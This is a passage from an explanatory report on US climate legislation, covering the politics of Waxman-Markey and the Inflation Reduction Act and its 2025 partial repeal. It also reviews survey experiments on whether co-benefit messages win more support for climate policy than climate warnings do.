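The 2009 bill, usually called Waxman-Markey after its sponsors Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, would have covered power plants, factories and refineries. EESI (2009) reported a government estimate that it would cost the average household between $80 and $111 a year. The House passed it on 26 June by 219 to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats against it, according to Faegre Drinker's *House Passes Comprehensive Clean Energy and Climate Change Bill* (2009).

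Waxman-Markey's supporters presented it as a jobs bill. Its full title listed creating clean energy jobs and achieving energy independence before global warming (govinfo's *American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009* (2009)). Speaker Nancy Pelosi closed the debate by asking members to remember four words: "jobs, jobs, jobs, and jobs" (Office of Nancy Pelosi's *American Clean Energy and Security Act Passes House* (2009)). So the bill belongs in the same box of the two-by-two table as Washington's 2018 fee.

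The Senate never voted on the cap-and-trade bill that the House passed in 2009. Most Senate bills need 60 votes out of 100 to overcome a filibuster, and when the effort collapsed in 2010, Democrats had 57 seats, plus two independents who usually voted with them. Supporters might have won a simple majority, but 44 House Democrats had voted No, and some Senate Democrats would probably have done the same. The political scientist Theda Skocpol later argued that supporters had bargained with industry and neglected to organise ordinary voters.

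### A procedure that needed only 50 senators

In 2021 Democrats held only 50 Senate seats, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking ties. They turned to budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass bills on spending, taxes and debt without a filibuster. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision in such a bill if it doesn't change spending or revenue, or changes them only incidentally. The parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises whether the objection is valid. If it is, keeping the provision takes 60 votes.

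Budget reconciliation rules made it hard to require power companies to use clean energy but easy to pay them for it. But the rules allow taxes as readily as tax credits, and either could pass with the same number of votes, so the procedure didn't force Democrats to choose subsidies over a carbon price.

It also gave every Democratic senator a veto, as long as Republicans stayed united. The two most likely to use it were Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona and Joe Manchin, who chaired the Senate's energy committee and represented West Virginia, a major coal state.

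### Two proposals that Democrats dropped

President Joe Biden's main climate proposal in 2021 was the Clean Electricity Performance Program. It would have paid power companies that increased their clean electricity by at least 4% a year and fined those that didn't. The power sector had never managed more than 2.3% in a year. The program was meant to raise the clean share of the country's electricity from 40% to 80% by 2030, at a cost of $150 billion. In one model, it alone accounted for more than a third of the emissions cuts in the Democrats' plans, according to E&E News' *‘More than one way’*.

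Manchin said that power companies were already moving to clean energy and that reliability would be "the big loser". The Irish Times' *Democrats weigh up carbon tax as key Biden climate proposal looks doomed* reported that he told the White House in October he would not support any bill that included the programme. The programme offered companies far more in payments than most carbon prices do, and drivers would have paid nothing at the pump. It still failed, so avoiding a visible charge was not enough to win the vote of Manchin, who objected to a policy that pushed power companies away from coal and gas.

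The carbon fee had come up a few weeks earlier, partly to raise money. Sinema was resisting higher tax rates, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked Ron Wyden, who chaired the finance committee, to draft a carbon price, according to the Star Tribune. The fee described in the Tax Policy Center's *Rethinking Climate Policy and IRS FAQs* would have started at $15 to $18 a ton. Coal companies, gas processors and oil refiners would have paid it, and lower-income workers would have received rebates or other help. Petrol might have been exempt, which supporters thought would let Biden keep his promise not to raise taxes on anyone earning less than $400,000.

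In early November, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse said that the White House and 49 of the 50 Senate Democrats supported a carbon fee of just under $20, with Manchin the only holdout (Dlouhy 2021, *Joe Manchin stands between the White House and its carbon-tax plan*). Whitehouse was trying to get the fee passed, and his count looks too high. Sinema had never publicly supported or ruled out a carbon tax, and Jon Tester of Montana had said, "It's just not going to work."

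House Democrats were sceptical too. Sean Casten of Illinois, in an interview quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*, doubted that any carbon pricing bill could win a majority of them. The House committees had already settled on tax incentives, the electricity programme and a methane fee, and their members didn't want to start again (Sobczyk, Koss and Dumain, 2021, *Carbon tax fight brews among Democrats*). The bill the House passed on 19 November contained neither a carbon price nor the electricity programme.

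Some Democrats opposed the fee because they worried that Republicans would call it a tax on the middle class while inflation was rising. Environmental justice groups objected that companies could pay and keep polluting in poor neighbourhoods. Casten, who had run clean-energy businesses, also opposed it, saying he had built projects because of incentives, never because his competitors' costs went up. He also disliked sending the revenue back to households when it could pay for more emissions cuts.

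Wyden argued for the fee on climate grounds, pointing to that year's storms, floods and wildfires. His opponents mostly answered with concerns about who would pay and what the money would do. None of these objections was about how supporters argued for the fee, which is fairly good evidence that the fee itself was the problem. But the Senate never voted on it, and politicians rarely admit that a different argument would have changed their minds. Democrats also planned the fee as an addition to the tax credits, so they could drop it and still have a climate bill.

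### The July agreement

The House bill then stalled in the Senate because Manchin thought the whole package, which covered childcare and much else, cost too much. He had spoken favourably of its climate provisions, according to S&P Global.

Talks resumed in 2022, but on 14 July Manchin again refused to support the energy and climate measures. His spokeswoman cited inflation of 9.1% (Bloomberg Government's *What to Know in Washington*). Four days later he was back in talks with Schumer. Democratic senator Chris Coons spent about 45 minutes trying to persuade him that the package wouldn't make inflation worse. Manchin and Schumer announced a deal on 27 July. Manchin later said in Columbia Energy Exchange's *Obstacles to Energy Consensus in Congress* that he and his staff wrote the bill "kind of in secrecy".

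The new bill was much smaller, with $369 billion for energy and climate and about $300 billion for reducing the deficit. Most of the money came from a 15% minimum tax on very large companies and from lower drug spending. Sinema held out for another week, until Schumer dropped a tax increase on investment managers. The Senate passed the bill by 51 votes to 50 on 7 August, with Harris casting the deciding vote, and the House passed it by 220 to 207 five days later.

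### What the law did

| Provision | What it offered or required | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity credits | Tax credits for generating clean power or building clean power plants | Larger for projects that met rules on wages, apprentices, American materials and location |
| Manufacturing credit | A tax credit for making solar, wind and battery parts | Production in the United States |
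| Vehicle credits | Up to $7,500 for a new electric car and $4,000 for a used one | Limits on buyers' income and car prices; sourcing rules for new cars |
| Oil and gas leasing | Regular sales of drilling rights on public land and at sea | New wind and solar rights there depended on these sales |
| Methane charge | A charge on large oil and gas facilities that leak too much | Leaks below a threshold were free |

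The production credit pays for each unit of electricity that a plant sells, while the investment credit covers part of the cost of building it. For example, a company spending $100 million on a big solar farm could claim an investment credit of $6 million, or $30 million if it paid prevailing wages and hired enough apprentices. Using enough American-made materials added another $10 million, and so did building in an "energy community", such as an area that had lost a coal mine. The co-benefits were therefore conditions for receiving most of the subsidy, as well as a way of describing the law.

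To qualify for the tax credit, electric cars had to be assembled in North America, and the full $7,500 depended on where the battery's parts and minerals came from. Wyden also made the electricity and fuel credits as broad as possible, covering nuclear power, hydrogen and carbon capture as well as wind and solar. He told Inside Climate News that he had done this to build a coalition (*After 25 Years of Futility, Democrats Finally Jettison Carbon Pricing*).

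Manchin won several concessions for fossil fuels. The law revived a 2021 offshore lease sale that a court had overturned and required three more that the government had cancelled. For ten years, the Interior Department had to offer oil and gas leases before it could approve new wind or solar projects on public land, as the Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 (IRA)* (2023) explains. The law also reserved at least $4 billion in tax credits for clean-energy factories in coal communities and made permanent a coal tax that funds benefits for miners with black lung disease. Democratic leaders promised Manchin a separate bill to speed up permits for pipelines and power lines. But the law also raised the royalties that oil and gas companies would pay on new leases.

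### The carbon price that passed

The methane charge was the first charge the federal government had put directly on greenhouse gas emissions. It was set to start at $900 per tonne of methane and rise to $1,500 after two years. This is equal to $36 and then $60 per tonne of carbon dioxide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act Methane Emissions Charge* (2025). The starting price was about twice that of the carbon fee Congress had dropped, which was less than $20 per tonne.

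But far fewer people would pay it. A gas producer, for example, owes nothing on leaks of up to 0.2% of the gas it sells. If it sells a million tonnes and leaks 3,000, it pays for 1,000 of them, or $900,000 at the starting rate. After exemptions, the Environmental Protection Agency expected the charge to cover only about 364 facilities and 0.3% of the country's emissions (Congressional Research Service (2026)). The law also gave the industry $1.55 billion in grants, mostly to help it cut methane leaks. Congress has since postponed the charge until 2034.

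Supporters said little about the methane fee. The Senate Democrats' *Summary of the Energy Security and Climate Change Investments* listed a programme "to reduce the leaks" and didn't mention that companies would have to pay. A fact sheet from Joe Manchin's office, *Inflation Reduction Act*, called the methane measures "practical, rather than punitive". Playing down the fee may have helped, but supporters could do so only because most voters would never be billed for it. Careful wording had done little to help Washington State's proposed carbon fee in 2018, which drivers would have paid at the pump.

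### Different arguments for different audiences

In his statement of 27 July, Manchin talked mainly about inflation, the national debt and energy security. He mentioned climate change, but promised to address it through "innovation rather than elimination", meaning the government would not force fossil fuels out before replacements were ready (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Manchin Supports Inflation Reduction Act Of 2022* (2022)). He told a West Virginia radio station that fossil energy was a "major driving force" in the bill. The Bulwark noted that on national television he called it a "red, white, and blue bill" and generally avoided the word "climate".

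The Senate Democrats' summary listed lower energy costs first, energy security and factory jobs second, and emissions cuts third, though its introduction also called the bill the biggest climate investment in American history. When Biden signed the law, he began with drug prices and health insurance before turning to the "climate crisis" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden at Signing of H.R. 5376*, 2022). He repeated that nobody earning less than $400,000 would pay more in federal taxes.

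Other Democrats led with the climate. Whitehouse's statement after the Senate vote was about carbon emissions and getting the planet into "the safe zone". At a celebration in September, Harris said the country had failed for decades to treat the climate crisis with enough urgency. *One of the reasons I ran for office* (2022), a politician's December tweet archived by Vote Smart, called climate change an "existential threat" and the law the biggest step against it. Democrats talked about climate a lot, but usually alongside lower bills and jobs, and Manchin talked about it least. The popular idea that they passed a climate law by not talking about climate is therefore only partly true.

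### Did the security argument win Manchin's vote?

Manchin has often said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed his mind. In an interview that August, he called the energy shock "the catapult that basically launched me" (Hot Air, *The Sinema-Manchin split that shaped Dems' deal*, 2022). The following January, he told an audience at Davos that the law had come about "because of the Ukrainian war". His account hasn't changed much since, and it explains why he reopened talks that most people thought were over.

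The security argument doesn't explain why Manchin refused in mid-July, almost five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and agreed less than two weeks later, because that argument hadn't changed. During those two weeks, colleagues were reassuring him about inflation, and he and Schumer were settling a bill that would cut the deficit by a large amount. The argument that mattered most at the end may have been that the bill would do no economic harm, which is different from promising a co-benefit.

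For Manchin, security also meant producing more American oil and gas, and the law required the government to offer more leases for drilling. If Democrats had made the same speeches about Russia but refused the lease sales, he might well have voted no.

### Message, majority and price

The co-benefit arguments won no Republican votes. The Republican Senate leader, Mitch McConnell, called the bill "green boondoggles" with "a false new label slapped on the front". Wyden said some Republicans had privately accepted the idea of technology-neutral tax credits but wouldn't break with McConnell. Thirteen years earlier, a carbon price had won eight Republican votes in the House. This suggests that a more attractive message and a subsidy together couldn't overcome party loyalty. It doesn't show that Republicans prefer carbon prices, because the parties had moved further apart since the earlier vote.

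The Inflation Reduction Act needed reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. It had the support of 50 senators and the vice president, too few to pass under the rules that stopped Waxman-Markey. With that much support, a carbon market could also have passed in 2022, while even a subsidy law would have failed in 2010.

Subsidies seem to have kept Democrats together. In 2009, 44 House Democrats voted against a carbon price, even though Pelosi had told them it was about jobs. In 2022, none voted against the tax credits. By then the party had fewer conservative members, and the bill also contained popular health measures, so the use of subsidies can't be the whole explanation. Supporters had promised jobs and energy independence both times, so it is also hard to attribute the different result to a switch from catastrophe arguments to co-benefit arguments.

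Manchin thinks the Biden administration promoted the law badly after it passed. Roll Call's *Manchin says Democrats’ 2022 reconciliation law boosted energy security* (2026) reports that he wishes he had named it the "Energy Security Act", and that he complained the administration had presented it as an environmental bill and said too little about record oil production.

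## Did jobs and factories protect the Inflation Reduction Act from repeal?

Jobs and factories protected parts of the Inflation Reduction Act. In July 2025, less than three years after the law passed, Congress ended its credits for electric cars and gave new wind and solar projects about a year to start construction. It kept the credits for nuclear power and made the one for carbon capture more generous. Republicans had won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2024, so they could rewrite the law through budget reconciliation, the same simple-majority procedure that Democrats had used to pass it.

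### How the law was meant to defend itself

The law's designers had hoped for the kind of policy feedback that probably helped save Washington State's carbon market. For this to work, a law has to give people something they value, such as a job at a new battery plant, and they have to notice the benefit and credit the law for it. If enough of them vote, lobby or organise to keep the law, politicians who dislike it may decide that repeal isn't worth the trouble.

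Concentrated benefits should be easier to defend than scattered ones. A company that receives $100 million a year can afford lobbyists to protect the money, while a hundred million taxpayers who each pay $1 have little reason to object.

The law seemed likely to win some Republican defenders. Republican districts were due to get 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs, which CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* describes as a deliberate political choice. Republicans also held the House so narrowly that they could lose only about three votes on a party-line bill. If the theory was right, a few members with new factories in their districts would be able to save the credits.

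### The letters from Republicans

On 9 March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked the chairman of the tax-writing committee not to repeal the credits wholesale. Utility Dive reported that 18 had taken that position the previous summer, and that the group now wanted any changes to be "targeted and pragmatic". Their letter (House Republicans, 2025) cited affordable energy first, then national security and well-paid jobs. A month later, several Senate Republicans (2025) warned their leader that full repeal could cause "significant disruptions". So co-benefit arguments persuaded some Republicans to defend the credits in public, although none of them had voted for the law.

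But few of the Republicans who supported the credits were willing to vote against their party over them. Asked how far he would go to defend the credits, Buddy Carter of Georgia said, "For me, it's not a red line" (Brugger, 2025, *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans*). The House passed its version of the bill in May by a single vote. Thirteen House Republicans, most of whom had just voted for it, then asked the Senate to "substantially and strategically" improve the energy provisions (E&E News, *13 House Republicans urge Senate to save green credits*). In July, only two House Republicans voted against the final bill.

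The bill also extended the 2017 tax cuts, and cutting the energy credits helped pay for them. Voting no to save a battery factory also meant voting against those tax cuts and against Trump, so we can't tell from the outcome how these members would have voted on the credits alone.

The letter-writers may still have won some concessions. The House text would have given wind and solar developers only 60 days to start building, but the final law gave them a year. Senators also dropped a proposed tax on wind and solar projects, according to the *Summary of Select Clean Energy Provisions in the Senate-Passed Budget Reconciliation Bill* from Sen. Jeanne Shaheen's office.

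### What ended and what survived

Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law, on 4 July 2025. The Congressional Research Service's two-part *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) sets out the law's main changes.

| Credit | Change in July 2025 | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| New, used and commercial electric vehicles | Ended for vehicles bought after 30 September 2025 | Drivers and businesses |
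| Home solar panels and efficient equipment | Ended after 31 December 2025 | Homeowners |
| New wind and solar power | Projects must start construction by 4 July 2026 or produce power by the end of 2027 | Energy developers |
| Hydrogen | Construction must start before 2028 instead of 2033 | Companies planning new plants |
| Making clean-energy parts | Kept, but at about half the expected cost; wind parts lose it after 2027 | Manufacturers |
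| New nuclear, geothermal and other clean power | Full credit for projects started until the early 2030s | Energy developers |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept | Plant owners |
| Carbon capture | Kept, and raised by about 40% for carbon that companies reuse | Oil, power and industrial companies |
| Clean fuels | Extended from 2027 to 2029, with a lower maximum for aviation fuel | Biofuel producers |

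Most of the surviving credits came with new limits on companies linked to certain foreign countries, particularly China. Wind and solar projects that had begun construction before 2025 kept their older credits. Congress also opened the manufacturing credit to producers of coal used in steelmaking, at 2.5% of their production costs.

### Did established industries keep more?

The theory fits the two ends of the table fairly well. About 488,000 people claimed the credit for new electric cars in 2023, typically worth around $6,700 each. They had already received their money, and most had no reason to lobby to keep the credit for later buyers. Nuclear plants have few owners, who would lose income every year if their credit disappeared. Oil companies can use captured carbon to push more oil out of old wells, a use that the Center on Global Energy Policy linked to the administration's commitment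 to oil and gas production. Biofuel makers had an established lobby and the support of farmers.

Wind and solar fit this explanation much worse. They had received federal tax credits for decades, and their developers were large companies with experienced lobbyists and projects across Republican states. Geothermal power, a far smaller industry, kept its full credit. Hydrogen companies had built very little, yet they got more time to start construction than wind and solar developers.

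A better explanation is that credits lasted when their recipients were on good terms with the party now in power. Trump often attacked wind turbines and solar panels, while Republicans were generally friendlier to nuclear power, oil and biofuels. But the industries Republicans favored were often also old and concentrated, so the nine rows in the table can't separate the two explanations very well.

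The size of the savings also mattered. Ending the three vehicle credits was expected to save about $190 billion by 2034. In 2023, Congress's tax estimators had projected that repealing the credit for existing nuclear plants would save only $25 billion over eight years. But they had projected $101 billion for the manufacturing credit, and Congress left about half of that in place. Factories seem to have provided some protection, especially for companies that made solar and battery parts.

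### Whether voters gave the law credit

Policy feedback also depends on ordinary voters, and the evidence about them is mixed. In the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, the political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd compared voters in counties that received clean-energy factories under Biden with voters in similar counties that did not. They found no sign that the factories won Kamala Harris extra votes in 2024.

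To find out why, they interviewed people around two Ford battery plants. Ford expected to create 1,700 jobs in Calhoun County, Michigan, and 5,000 in Hardin County, Kentucky, or one for every 22 residents there. Almost everyone interviewed recognised the jobs as an important benefit, but most local leaders credited state money and thought the plants would survive without federal incentives. The main exceptions were leaders in the construction and electrical trades, who clearly saw the connection to federal policy.

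The local leaders had a point, since Ford announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the law passed. They also had little help making the connection from the two areas' federal legislators, who publicly linked the projects to federal support only once, in a tweet by Senator Debbie Stabenow. Republicans from the same areas regularly criticised electric vehicles and China's role in making them.

Opponents of the Michigan plant were better organised than its beneficiaries. The opponents already lived nearby, while many of the plant's future workers hadn't yet arrived. In an August 2024 primary, three challengers who campaigned against local officials' support for the plant won seats on the township board. Some people who had helped bring in the plants cared about keeping "this project" rather than the policy behind it, because they believed the money was already secure. They were too optimistic.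 In December 2025 Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric-vehicle batteries and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

*Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026), which examined the "energy communities" that qualified for the law's location bonus, is more favorable to the theory. After the law passed, renewable investment in these communities was 33% higher than in comparable counties. Support for renewable-energy policies rose more where the bonus brought more projects, especially among Republicans. This is compatible with the election result. Few people choose a president based on a tax credit, so a Republican can come to like subsidies for a local wind farm and still vote for Trump.

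Ted Nordhaus, in *After the Green Vortex*, called the repeal "the nail in the coffin" for the theory behind the law, because the spending had won neither Democratic victories nor Republican votes in districts that benefited. That seems too strong, because Republicans kept some of the credits. Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it* defends the strategy, with reservations, and notes that a backlash nearly always follows a big law passed by one party.

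### Cancelled projects and a new permitting law

Companies cancelled $57 billion of planned clean-energy investment in 2025, equal to 41% of what they announced that year, compared with $11 billion, or 5%, in 2023. Peck and Tucker (2026), in *Where America's Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand*, found that 64% of the investment cancelled since July 2025 had lost some or all of its subsidy. But 49% of newly announced projects were going ahead without the full credits, so losing a subsidy often didn't stop a project. The administration was also holding up permits for wind and solar projects, which makes it hard to say how many cancellations the tax changes caused.

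The losses continued in 2026. Cancellations of power and industrial projects reached a record $17 billion in the second quarter, including one hydrogen project worth $7 billion, according to Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor*. Cancellations fell to about $8 billion in the third quarter. Total clean investment that quarter was $59 billion, 22% less than a year earlier, and investment in factories was the lowest since early 2023 (Clean Investment Monitor's *US Q3 2026 Update* (2026)). Part of the annual drop is because investment a year earlier was raised by a rush to buy electric cars before their tax credit expired in September 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, electric cars had fallen to 5.9% of new car sales (Axios' *Clean energy hurt but resilient one year after GOP budget law* (2026)).

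Factories built with a law's support can last even after the subsidy for new ones ends. Companies mostly kept opening the factories they had already built. The number of operating plants making solar, wind, battery and electric-vehicle products rose from 305 in early 2025 to 418 by the third quarter of 2026, according to Clean Investment Monitor's *The State of US Clean Energy Supply Chains in 2026* (2026). No wind factories were under construction.

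Democrats won back the House in November 2026 (Patteson (2026), *Incoming Democratic majorities will try to swing pendulum back on clean energy*). On 3 December, before the new members took office, Trump signed a bipartisan law to speed up permits for energy projects. The renewable and fossil fuel industries both supported it, while many environmental groups and most Democrats opposed it (Geman (2026), *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*). The law limits a president's power to cancel permits and lets developers sue over unreasonable delays (Plumer and Halper (2026), *Trump to Sign Bill That Could Curb His Attacks*). Those protections could help wind and solar companies a good deal, but they don't replace the lost tax credits.

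### Have carbon charges lasted any better?

Australia repealed its carbon price after two years. Julia Gillard's Labor government had introduced it in July 2012 at A$23 a tonne, charging a few hundred large emitters and using part of the revenue to cut income taxes and raise pensions. Tony Abbott promised to "axe the tax", won the 2013 election, and persuaded Parliament to repeal it in July 2014. He let households keep the tax cuts and pension increases, and the Senate blocked his attempts to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public green bank that Labor had created alongside the carbon price. These benefits outlasted the carbon price, much as policy feedback theory predicts, but they did not prevent its repeal.

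Canada's fuel charge lasted longer. The federal government introduced it in 2019 in provinces without an adequate carbon price of their own, and returned most of the money to households. This plan was close to the one Douenne and Fabre had tested in France, and it should have created millions of beneficiaries. Conservatives nevertheless made repeal a central promise, and in 2025 the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, ended the charge shortly before an election. His government stopped it by regulation from 1 April, then proposed removing it permanently from the statute (Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price from Canadian law* (2025)).

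Carney kept the carbon price on large industrial emitters, which the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025) called "fair and effective". Drivers don't see that price at the pump, and companies have already planned around it. But keeping it has involved compromise. In May 2026, Carney and Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, agreed that the province's effective price would reach $130 a tonne only by 2040. The Canadian Press' *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada’s emissions* (2026) reported on an analysis projecting that the deal would have little effect on emissions.

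Charging companies instead of drivers probably helps a carbon price survive, but it wasn't enough in Australia, where Abbott could still blame the price for higher electricity bills.

### Passing a law and keeping it

The subsidies that helped the Inflation Reduction Act pass also made it tempting to repeal, since a later Congress could cancel future credits and spend the money on something else. Repealing a carbon price, by contrast, reduces government revenue. Voters in Washington State would have lost money for transport and clean air if they had ended their carbon market, whereas Canada had promised most of its revenue to households and could stop collecting it without closing many programmes.

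A law that passes with the support of the people in power still needs some support from their successors to last. Wyden's broad electricity credits had widened the coalition in 2022, but nothing kept that coalition together afterwards, and in 2025 Republicans could remove wind and solar from the credits while leaving the rest in place.

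## Do co-benefit messages win more support for climate policy than warnings of catastrophe?

Co-benefit messages sometimes win slightly more support than climate warnings, but the advantage is small and depends on the co-benefit. Health messages do best, while messages about jobs and growth usually do no better than the ordinary climate argument. A policy's cost to people and anything packaged with it affect support much more than the reason its advocates give.

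The ordinary climate argument in these experiments is mostly about floods, heat and rising seas, rather than the small chance of ruin that Weitzman wrote about. The closest any experiment came to a catastrophe argument was a deliberately gloomy message that researchers tested in 63 countries.

### Beliefs about co-benefits in 24 countries

Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2015), in *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries, most of them university students. They asked people to imagine their country after it had acted on climate change and say whether economic development, pollution, public morals and so on would be better or worse. They then asked how willing people were to vote for green politicians, save energy at home, or donate part of a $150 prize they might win.

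People who expected climate action to bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring society, were more willing to act. These expectations were linked to willingness to act about as strongly as the belief that climate change is important. The links also held among the 908 participants who doubted that climate change was real. Expecting less pollution and disease had the weakest link, which is a problem for campaigners who rely on arguments about clean air.

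But Bain and colleagues measured correlations, as they acknowledge, and didn't show anyone a message. The cause could run the other way, since someone who already wants climate action has a reason to believe it will make the country richer and kinder. A sceptic who hears about green growth may not come to believe in it.

### Experiments that changed only the reason

Bernauer and McGrath (2016) tested messages in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, using some of the wording from an earlier study by Bain's team. In two experiments, they randomly assigned 1,664 Americans to read that climate policy would reduce climate risks, help the economy, strengthen communities or improve health. They then measured participants' support for government action, willingness to change their own behaviour, and willingness to get involved politically.

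The co-benefit messages made no significant difference to any of the three. They didn't work on sceptics either, and some of the largest estimated effects in that group were negative, though these could easily be due to chance. Bernauer and McGrath's explanation is that people have already heard so many competing claims about climate policy that one more paragraph changes little.

The researchers advised governments to keep climate risk as the main justification, because switching would use up money and attention for an uncertain gain. That is sensible if switching would take a lot of either, but the experiments found that climate risk and co-benefits won about equal support. They could also have missed a modest effect. With 400 people in each of two groups, the difference between the groups on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A large effect is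 therefore unlikely, but a gain of two or three points is still possible.

*How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* (Singh and Swanson, 2017) examined whether the effect depends on party. Singh and Swanson recruited 1,053 Americans through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some participants read a paragraph describing climate change as a threat to national security, human rights or the environment, while others read nothing. Half of the paragraphs named an official source, such as the Department of Defense. Everyone then rated the importance of climate policy from 0 to 10.

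People who read no paragraph gave climate policy an average rating of 7.14, and none of the paragraphs significantly raised that rating. Republicans who saw a paragraph with a named source rated climate policy 1.5 to 2 points lower than other Republicans did. The gap was largest when the source was the National Academy of Sciences.

The size of that backlash is uncertain, because each group had only about 150 people and only some of them were Republicans. Republicans also didn't rank climate change any lower when Singh and Swanson asked them to compare it with terrorism, nuclear weapons and other global problems. All three paragraphs were warnings, so the experiment didn't test a promise of jobs or cheaper energy. The "security" paragraph was about drought, refugees and military planning, not the oil and gas supply that concerned Manchin. Campaigners planning to use a security argument should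 probably check which kind of security their audience cares about.

### Health messages

*Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (Chan, Koh and colleagues, 2026) is the newest overview, and it covers only health. It reviews 54 studies of written messages, with 183,486 participants in total. More than two-thirds of the studies took place in the United States.

Health messages increased support for environmental policy in four of the five experiments that compared them with no message or an unrelated one. They did better than messages about the environment in five studies and no better in four. They did better than economic messages in all three studies that compared the two. So the experimental evidence is stronger for a health argument than for the jobs argument Democrats have favoured.

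The evidence is still not very strong. The studies differed too much for Chan and colleagues to calculate an average effect, so the review gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Only eight of the 44 randomised trials met at least three of five quality criteria, though many of the others may just not have reported how they assigned people to groups. The review also left out unpublished studies, and experiments that find no effect are often harder to publish.

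A health message isn't always a co-benefit message. A warning that heatwaves will kill people is closer to a climate warning than to a promise of cleaner air. Of the 30 studies about climate change, nine described the health benefits of climate policies, six described the harm that climate change does to health, and 15 described both. Participants in one study found sentences about the health benefits of climate policy clearer and more useful than sentences about the risks. In another study, on the loss of species, people who read a more catastrophic version of the same facts felt less threatened.

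Health messages did little to make people act. Four experiments recorded whether participants took a step such as clicking through to a petition. In two of them the health message made no difference, and in the other two fewer people acted after the health message than after a standard climate message.

### A gloomy message in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One approach was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The control group read a passage from a literary text. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) points out that a single large test is easier to interpret than many separate ones, which may differ in participants, questions and time of year.

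The gloomy message had a different effect on each outcome:

- It increased willingness to share a climate fact on social media by 12.1%, more than any other approach.
- It lowered support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low or moderate.
- It reduced the effort people put into a tedious number-checking task that paid for planting real trees.

Impatience may explain the tree-planting result, since the task came last and the approaches that reduced planting also took the longest. Adjusting for time removed only some of the negative effects.

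The drop in policy support matters more for legislation. Doubters were a minority in this sample, where average belief in climate change was 85.7 out of 100. But a losing campaign needs some doubters, and a message that believers share widely will reach them too. Lindahl and colleagues' climate introduction divided Europeans in a similar way. The evidence on doubters is less direct than the other results because Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated people's earlier beliefs with a statistical model instead of asking about them beforehand.

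The best approach for increasing policy support was to have people write a letter for a child to read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change. It raised average support by 2.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. None of the 11 approaches centred on jobs, health or lower bills, so we can't tell whether a co-benefit message would have done better. But the letter's effect was small even though researchers had chosen the best of 36 proposed ideas and refined them with other experts.

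### What happens when the policy costs money

*Factors and framing effects in support for net zero policies* (Poortinga, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2023) lets readers compare the effect of a message with the effect of a financial cost. The researchers described eight policies to a random sample of 5,665 people in the United Kingdom. Some people read a neutral description, and others read the same description with added text about climate, health or economic benefits. Everyone rated their support from 1 to 5. The researchers then asked how people would feel if the policy cost them money.

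| Policy | Most successful message | Gain over neutral description | Change when the policy has a personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric car subsidies | Health | +0.40 | −0.73 |
| Taxing products by environmental impact | Health | +0.31 | −0.23 |
| Sustainable pension funds | Climate | +0.20 | −1.38 |
| Ending sales of gas boilers | Health | +0.14 | −0.79 |
| Low-traffic neighbourhoods | Health | +0.14 | −1.09 |
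| More vegetarian food in public canteens | Health | +0.10 | −0.92 |
| Higher taxes on meat and dairy | Health | +0.09 | −0.36 |
| Higher taxes on frequent flyers | Health | +0.04 | −0.84 |

Most of the gains in the table are too small to distinguish from chance. For electric car subsidies, where framing mattered most, the climate message raised support by 0.34 points and the economic message by 0.31, so almost any stated benefit helped. Even there, the choice of message explained only 1.5% of the variation in people's answers.

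Mentioning a cost had a larger effect for seven of the eight policies. That comparison somewhat favours cost, because a follow-up question that mentions only a drawback invites people to lower their rating. Poortinga and colleagues didn't ask a matching follow-up about a personal benefit.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which Bechtel and Scheve randomly varied how much a global climate agreement would cost households. According to Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023), support fell by 20 percentage points when the cost rose from 1% to 2% of GDP.

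Advocates can also describe the same cost more gently. In *The Effect of Framing and Normative Messages in Building Support*, Hurlstone, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) asked 1,200 Australians how deep a cut in emissions they would accept. Some read that cuts would lower incomes below the level expected in 2020. Others read that incomes would still rise, but by less. The second group accepted slightly larger cuts, but the wording explained only about half a percent of the variation in answers. The wording made no difference among people who could also see what others had chosen.

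### Adding jobs and housing to the package

Studies that change the policy itself find larger gains in support. In a conjoint experiment, people judge policy packages whose parts vary at random, so the effects of the other parts average out when researchers compare packages with and without a given part. If 55% of people support packages with a job guarantee and 45% support packages without one, the guarantee adds ten percentage points. That gain comes from adding the guarantee to the law, not from framing the same law differently.

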